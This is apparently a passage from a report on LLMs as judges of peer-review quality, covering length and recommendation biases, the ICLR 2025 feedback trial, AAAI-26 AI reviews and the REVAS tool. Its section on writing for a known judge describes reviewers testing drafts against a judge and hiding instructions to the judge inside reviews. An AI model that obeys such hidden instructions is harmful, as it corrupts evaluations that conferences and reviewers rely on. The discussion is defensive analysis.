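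None of these studies tests whether changing only a review's recommendation changes an LLM judge's score. This would be simple to test with Xu and colleagues' procedure of scoring a review before and after a single change.

Researchers could remove the paper score and any sentence that states a recommendation from 400 reviews. They would then make three otherwise identical versions of each review, one recommending acceptance, one recommending rejection and one with no recommendation. The judge would score each version without seeing the others.

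The main difficulty is that a recommendation can contradict the rest of the review. If a reviewer describes a fatal error and then recommends "strong accept", a judge should rate the review lower. The researchers would therefore need reviews of borderline papers, where the same comments could reasonably support either acceptance or rejection. On the NeurIPS scale, they could change a 3 to a 4 instead of a 1 to a 6. They should also choose recent papers, because the real decisions on older ones may be in a model's training data.

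If the changes in score had a standard deviation of one point, 400 reviews would give a standard error of 0.05 (1/√400). The experiment could reliably detect an average shift of about 0.15 points, roughly a tenth of the gap among authors. A test for a negligible shift would show whether a small measured shift was good evidence of fairness or inconclusive.

Even a clear result would show only how the stated verdict affects the judge. Critical reviews also tend to have a different tone and fewer compliments, and either might influence the judge. Testing tone would require another set of rewrites that softened or sharpened the language without changing the criticisms.

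### Asking the judge to behave

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Fichtl and colleagues added conciseness to their rubric, which might discourage a judge from rewarding filler. They didn't compare scores with and without it, and none of the other studies tests such a criterion on padded reviews. A crude version could also lead the judge to penalise a long review that needed the space to explain six separate problems.

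More elaborate prompts don't always reduce the preference for length. The elaborate prompt in Soumik's table made the judge reason step by step and score five criteria, including completeness. The judge also saw each pair in both orders. With this setup, four of the five judges preferred longer answers more strongly than with the simple prompt, and GPT-4o went from neutral to +0.28. Soumik found no strategy that reduced the preference for length in all the models.

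On a separate set of 400 comparisons, the same prompt raised Claude's agreement with human preferences from 58% to 69.5%, the largest improvement among the five judges. Claude's preference for length also moved from −0.12 to +0.14. The filler test had only 50 pairs, so this shift may be partly chance. But people also prefer longer answers, and a judge could agree with them more often by copying that preference. Developers who tune a prompt against human ratings should also run a filler test before using the prompt.

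Hiding the recommendation is easy, since software can delete the paper score before the judge reads the review. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this for *RottenReviews*, but they didn't measure whether it changed any scores. Deleting the number would remove only part of the information, because reviewers often repeat their verdict in the text and their criticisms give a good idea of it. The version without a recommendation in the experiment above would show how much difference the deletion makes.

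### Taking length out of the comparison

A more direct remedy is to compare texts of equal length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges choose between summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners averaged only about 13–14 words more than losers. The researchers then had the LLMs that wrote the summaries revise them until a word-counting program confirmed that each was close to a tenth of its article's length. After that, the longer summary won 57% of the decided comparisons.

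This worked better than the prompts, but it is hard to apply to reviews. A summary has a natural target length, while the right length for a review depends on the paper's problems. Cutting every review to 400 words would remove padding from some, but it would also remove substance from others.

Alternatively, a statistical correction could estimate how much scores rise with length and subtract that amount. It has the same weakness, because longer reviews sometimes contain more useful points and the correction would also remove credit for those. To estimate the bias alone, the researchers would need padded versions of the same reviews.

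Another option is to have an LLM condense each review before anyone scores it. Xu and colleagues did this as a first step in GEM, their measure of how well one review predicts another. GPT-4o turned each review into a list of short lines such as "The reviewer criticizes...", which removed most of the style and filler. But they also told it to leave out specific details of the paper's content, so a vague complaint about weak experiments and a precise account of a missing comparison could end up as nearly the same line. A judge of review quality would need a condensed version that keeps those details.

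### Several judges

A panel of different models can cancel out biases that point in opposite directions. With the simple prompt, the five judges in Soumik's study had an average length preference of +0.18, well below Llama's +0.44 but still above zero. Three judges favoured filler, and Claude's slight preference for brevity was too small to offset this.

Averaging the models' judgements won't help much if they share a bias. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same classification for most of the measures Amirshahi and colleagues tested, and all four judges in the news study preferred longer summaries.

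Judging each pair in both orders addresses a different bias, a preference for an answer because of its position, and is more useful for some tasks than others. Zarei and colleagues forced judges to choose between summaries of similar length, and 24–53% of the choices flipped when the order changed, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Letting judges declare a tie and making them reflect on each criterion reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%. Soumik, by contrast, found almost no preference for either position when he showed judges two identical answers and allowed ties.

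Three of Soumik's judges became less accurate on a set of harder comparisons with one clearly better answer when each pair was judged in both orders and conflicting verdicts were counted as a tie. Their accuracy fell by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points because this method discarded some correct verdicts. Such ties could hide a real difference between a good review and one that is only fluent.

To build a useful panel, a conference would need to know how each model is biased when it judges reviews the conference has received. The conference could pad and reword a hundred old reviews, have every candidate model score both versions, and choose models whose errors are small or are in opposite directions. It would have to repeat the test whenever a provider updated one of the models.

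## What can go wrong when these judgements are put to use?

Biased judgements of reviews do harm mainly when people act on them. Researchers use these judgements to decide whether an experiment improved reviewing, or whether an AI system reviews as well as people do. Conferences use them to decide which reviewers to reward or punish.

### The ICLR 2025 feedback trial

The largest experiment of this kind tested whether an LLM could help reviewers improve their reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly divided the papers at ICLR 2025 into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. This assigned 22,467 reviews to get feedback and left 22,364 as controls.

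An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 searched it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It then sent the reviewer its suggestions, usually three or four, which the authors and area chairs never saw. It sent none if it found nothing to improve or if the suggestions failed an automatic quality check. After these exclusions, 18,946 reviews received feedback. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions.

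About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, compared with 9% in the control group. Reviews grew by an average of 21 words in the feedback group and 7 in the control group, so the offer of feedback added 14 words. Reviewers who revised after getting suggestions added 80 words, but they may already have been more diligent than the rest.

Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 reviews came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they were given, so the result doesn't cover reviewers who adopted fewer.

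Length might explain a little of that preference or most of it. In the NeurIPS trial, about 490 words of padding raised scores by 0.56 points, so 80 words would raise them by only 0.09 points if the effect is proportional. But the NeurIPS evaluators saw one version each, whereas the ICLR raters compared two versions of the same review. When two texts are nearly identical, a slight liking for the longer one can decide almost every comparison. The 89% measures how often the raters preferred the revision, not by how much.

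The revisions that Thakkar and colleagues print vary in quality. One reviewer had called an assumption "strong" without saying why. After the feedback, the reviewer cited two earlier papers that avoided the assumption and named the appendix where one of them did so. Another reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The system suggested two questions about other visual tasks, and the reviewer copied both word for word. The questions may have been useful to the paper's authors, but the reviewer added nothing new.

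The preprint cites the NeurIPS finding on length bias as a reason to consider LLMs for judging reviews, but reports no adjustment for length in the preference test. In their summary for the conference's blog, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar present the 89% as improved quality and the extra words as a sign of more detail. Goldberg and colleagues later cited the trial as an example of research to which their findings apply, and warned that length bias can distort how effective LLMs appear.

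Some of the trial's other outcomes also measure length. Authors' replies to reviews in the feedback group were 48 words (6%) longer, and the reviewers' answers were 6 words longer. Thakkar and colleagues take this as a sign of engagement, but authors may just have had more questions to answer.

A better test would keep the benefit of randomisation by having raters score random reviews from both groups, whether or not the reviewer revised them. To control for length, the raters could also compare each revision with its original plus 80 words of filler.

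Interviews and surveys give a more mixed picture than the 89%. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that ICLR reviewers considered the suggestions relevant but questioned whether they had much substance. In one participant's example, the reviewer had already told the authors which family of models to test. The system called this helpful, then suggested also asking why the authors had chosen a different family and what limitations that might cause. Following this advice would have lengthened a criticism that the authors could already act on.

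### Are AI reviews better, or just longer?

Length is a bigger problem when comparing AI and human reviews, because their lengths differ by much more than 80 words. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had five LLMs each review five papers submitted to the *British Medical Journal*. An experienced editor scored these 25 reviews and 10 human ones with the Review Quality Instrument.

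The AI reviews averaged 4.12 out of 5 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, against 2.70 for the human reviews. They also scored higher on constructiveness (4.00 against 3.00), and the gap was largest for comments about writing, tables and figures (3.72 against 1.80). These gaps are large, but they come from one editor and five papers. The published abstract doesn't include word counts or specify whether the editor knew which reviews were AI-written. The rating instrument also gives higher scores for extensive discussion, which favours a system that comments on everything.

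Alahdab and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. In the full study, they plan to cover 200 submissions to four journals and use a second editor to check the first. They also plan to ask authors about the human and AI reviews after the journal's first decision. By then, authors may blame the human reviewers for a rejection that the AI reviews did not influence.

The Munich study by Fichtl and colleagues does report review lengths. It also measures how many of the human reviewers' criticisms each review covers, which doesn't depend on anyone's general impression. The researchers calculated the human figure by comparing each reviewer with the paper's other reviewers.

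| | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Words per review, ICLR | 3,447 | 454 |
| Words per review, *Nature Communications* | 1,306 | 550 |
| Strengths and criticisms per review (median) | 36 | 11 |
| Human criticisms covered, ICLR | 52% | 27% |
| Human criticisms covered, *Nature Communications* | 33% | 14% |
| LLM judge's overall score, ICLR (1 to 7) | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| LLM judge's conciseness score, ICLR (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 4.4 |

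At ICLR, GPT-5 covered nearly twice as many of the human criticisms as a person did, but used more than seven times as many words. To adjust for this, Fichtl and colleagues worked out how many criticisms one human reviewer typically made of each paper. They then averaged GPT-5's coverage over every possible selection of that many criticisms from its review. After this adjustment, GPT-5 covered about as many of the human criticisms as a person did.

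The adjustment may slightly understate GPT-5's performance, because it assumes the model would choose its criticisms at random. A good reviewer limited to as many criticisms as a person makes would choose the most important ones, and GPT-5 did cover 46% of the criticisms rated essential but only 12% of the minor ones. On the other hand, the adjustment equalises the number of criticisms but not their length, and GPT-5 used roughly twice as many words per point.

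The LLM judge, also GPT-5, gave human reviewers higher scores only on conciseness. Its scores therefore reflected the difference in length, but it still gave the AI reviews nearly full marks overall. A researcher with only these scores would conclude that GPT-5 was far better than the human reviewers, while the adjusted coverage suggests that it mostly wrote more.

GPT-5 also scored the ICLR papers higher than people did, with an average of 6.8 compared with 4.3. If the papers' authors had judged the reviews, author-outcome bias would also have favoured GPT-5.

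### How people rated the AI reviews at AAAI

The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, left scores and recommendations out of their AI reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system based on GPT-5 reviewed each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. OpenAI donated the computing credits. Each AI review was labelled and appeared alongside the usual human ones.

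Authors, reviewers and chairs could then rate individual reviews, AI or human, by marking their agreement with statements from −2 to 2. The survey drew 5,834 responses. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, including these five:

| Criterion | Lead of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors | 0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent hadn't considered | 0.61 |
| Useful suggestions on presentation | 0.54 |
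| Useful suggestions on research design | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 |

They did worse on the other three. Respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

The overall figures can mislead because authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors gave every review a 0 and everyone else gave every review a 1, AI reviews would average 0.71 and human reviews 0.35, even though no rater preferred either kind. Biswas and colleagues also analysed authors separately from reviewers and chairs, and those comparisons are a better guide. The differences were consistently larger among authors.

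Author-outcome bias could be one reason. Authors whose papers failed in the first round received the survey along with the decision. Their human reviews had low scores, while the AI review gave no verdict. Authors at NeurIPS marked down reviews that recommended rejection, so the lack of a verdict may have helped the AI reviews considerably. But authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough, so anger about rejection can't be the whole explanation. Authors may also get more out of a long list of suggestions than reviewers do.

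Length may also have helped the AI reviews, and the survey analysis doesn't adjust for it. In the NeurIPS trial, padding raised the Coverage score more than any other, and coverage is similar to being "thorough". Excessive length was one of the five most common complaints about the AI reviews in written comments, but readers can find a review tiresome and still call it thorough. The AI reviews' lead on technical errors is harder to explain by length alone, although padding raised scores on every criterion in the NeurIPS trial.

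The labels could have raised or lowered the ratings. Nearly 58% of respondents said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful, and people who answer a voluntary survey about AI may have stronger views than most.

Biswas and colleagues also ran a test that didn't rely on readers' opinions. They had an LLM plant 783 errors, one at a time, in copies of 120 published papers. The AAAI system's reviews found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for reviews from a single prompt. The test resembles the 1998 study in which researchers invented a flawed manuscript, and it is better evidence of error-finding than a survey. However, no human reviewers took the test, and the scoring didn't penalize false alarms. Two people who inspected 35 of the planted errors agreed that only 22 were serious enough to belong in a review.

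### Writing for a known judge

Prizes and penalties give reviewers a reason to tailor their reviews to whoever scores them. According to Kim, Lee and Lee, ten of 14 major AI conferences publicly recognised outstanding reviewers in 2024, and some also gave them non-cash rewards.

A reviewer who knew that an LLM would choose the winners could have another LLM polish the text, add headings and attach a table number to every criticism. In the Munich study, GPT-5's reviews averaged 42 references to numbered sections of the paper, compared with 0.2 in human reviews. A judge that counted such references would rank almost any machine-written review above almost any human one.

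Reviewers can also test drafts on an automatic judge before submitting a review. Suppose harmless rewording changes a review's score at random, with a standard deviation of half a point on a seven-point scale. A reviewer who tries ten versions and submits the highest-scoring one will gain about 0.77 points on average without improving the review, which is more than padding added at NeurIPS. Flattery and padding can sway people too, but reviewers can't test ten drafts on an area chair before choosing which to submit.

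A cruder trick is to hide instructions to the judge in the review. Fichtl and colleagues cite research showing that LLM reviewers are vulnerable to instructions hidden in papers, and an LLM that judges reviews could have the same weakness.

The AAAI organisers kept their exact prompts secret to make both kinds of manipulation harder. Secrecy helps, but probably not for long. The two models Amirshahi and colleagues tested as judges responded similarly to rewording on most measures, so a reviewer could practise on a different model from the one the conference uses. A secret rubric also leaves honest reviewers unsure what the conference wants from them.

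### Penalties and appeals

Wrongly penalising a reviewer does more damage than wrongly rewarding one. In 2025, CVPR, a computer vision conference, rejected 19 papers because meta-reviewers had flagged one of the authors as a "highly irresponsible" reviewer. Kim, Lee and Lee report that the conference might otherwise have accepted them. Under a similar rule in force since May 2025, ACL Rolling Review may bar such reviewers from submitting work in the next cycle. The people in charge decide each case, and the offences include writing extremely terse reviews. Penalising such reviews is reasonable, but it gives reviewers another reason to pad.

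If an automatic judge were used to identify reviewers who write deficient reviews, even a fairly accurate one would wrongly flag many reviewers. ACL Rolling Review had 10,636 reviewers in its May 2026 cycle. Suppose 2% of them, about 213, wrote deficient reviews, and the judge was as accurate as *TADDLE* was in its small test, where it caught 21 of 28 deficient reviews and wrongly flagged two of the other 62. The judge would catch about 160 of the 213 and wrongly flag about 336 reviewers, so about two-thirds of those flagged would not have written deficient reviews. Kuznetsov and colleagues had good reason to warn against using their score to police reviewers.

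An accused reviewer needs to know which sentence was at fault and why. They can check and dispute a specific claim, such as "the experiment you call missing is in Section 5", but not a bare score of 2.8. The reviewer's co-authors also need a way to appeal, because a penalty can get their joint paper rejected even though they had no part in the review.

Somebody must also be responsible for the decision. A rule that a human confirms every penalty offers little protection if the human has no time to read the review. AAAI screened its own AI reviews more carefully. A second LLM flagged possible problems, such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and the organisers read every flagged review. That LLM also rated each review's quality and the effort behind it, but without seeing the papers, so it could judge only how good the reviews looked.

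### Keeping the paper private

A judge can't check whether a criticism is true without reading the paper, which is usually unpublished and confidential. The review is confidential too, and often describes the paper's main idea.

Organisers have dealt with this in different ways. AAAI had an agreement that OpenAI would not keep any of the text. Alahdab and colleagues used a private workspace that the *British Medical Journal*'s publisher rents from Google. The strictest option is to run a model on the organisers' own computers, which rules out most of the strongest models. Judging the review without the paper is simpler still, but it would let confidently worded false criticisms through.

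Many venues already restrict how reviewers may use AI. In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues collected the policies of 63 AI conferences and 48 medical journals.

| Policy on reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Partly allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| Venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 | 1 |

Of the 18 medical journals that partly allow AI, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript. These rules cover people writing reviews, not organisers judging them. Still, a journal with such a rule would have to explain why it may itself give a paper to a chatbot when judging reviews.

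### Human scoring is no safe alternative

Conferences would still face these problems if they left the scoring to people. Human evaluators also reward padding and often disagree, and authors favour reviewers who liked their paper. Human ratings can also be hard to appeal against, since area chairs usually don't give reasons for theirs.

Area chairs are also short of time. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports 17,087 submissions and only 1,424 qualified area chairs, or 12 papers each, up from about seven in January. With three reviews per paper, an area chair would have 36 reviews to judge, on top of making recommendations about the papers.

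Conferences use such judgements anyway. Area chairs at ACL Rolling Review mark a review as a "Great Review" if they find it strong, decisive, helpful and well written. At least two of those criteria reward style, and a reviewer with honest doubts about a paper may not sound decisive. An LLM judge should therefore have to do better than this kind of scoring, rather than match a perfect evaluator.

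### What ACL Rolling Review is trying

ACL Rolling Review is also testing an automatic scorer, but only to advise reviewers. Its *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes an optional tool from TU Darmstadt and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. A reviewer pastes in the weaknesses section of a draft review, and REVAS points out comments that could be better. It doesn't suggest content, and its scores aren't used in decisions about papers or reviewers. The review form lets reviewers tell the authors that they used it.

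In March 2026, REVAS checked comments on the four aspects that Sadallah and colleagues had defined, such as actionability. In May, it added checks for ten kinds of lazy criticism listed in the reviewer guidelines, such as "the method is too simple". MBZUAI's website for the tool now lists thirteen kinds and lets reviewers attach the paper. The models run on the university's own computers.

REVAS and the ICLR system can give reviewers conflicting advice. The ICLR system often encouraged reviewers to specify which extra analyses or comparisons they wanted, while REVAS warns against listing an extra experiment as a weakness unless the paper's claims depend on it. A reviewer who follows one tool's advice could therefore lose marks from the other.

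The website's instruction to reviewers is to "Refine, re-run, repeat" until the review is rigorous and fair. That is harmless while the score is private advice, and may well lead to clearer reviews. If the same score determined who won a prize, reviewers could re-run their reviews to learn what raises it.

The evidence so far is limited. In the March trial, REVAS flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. The scores improved after the reviewers edited their text, but REVAS itself assigned them. Changing a sentence because a tool flagged it will usually raise that tool's score, whether or not the authors notice any benefit. ACL Rolling Review calls the results promising and says that a wider evaluation is needed.

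ACL Rolling Review plans to look at whether authors complain less about reviews written with REVAS. That is a more independent test, but reviewers who volunteer to check their drafts are probably careful already, and authors complain more when the scores are low. The platform could avoid the first problem by offering REVAS to a random half of reviewers and comparing complaints about everyone in the two halves, including those who never opened the tool. It could reduce the second by comparing complaints about reviews that gave similar scores.
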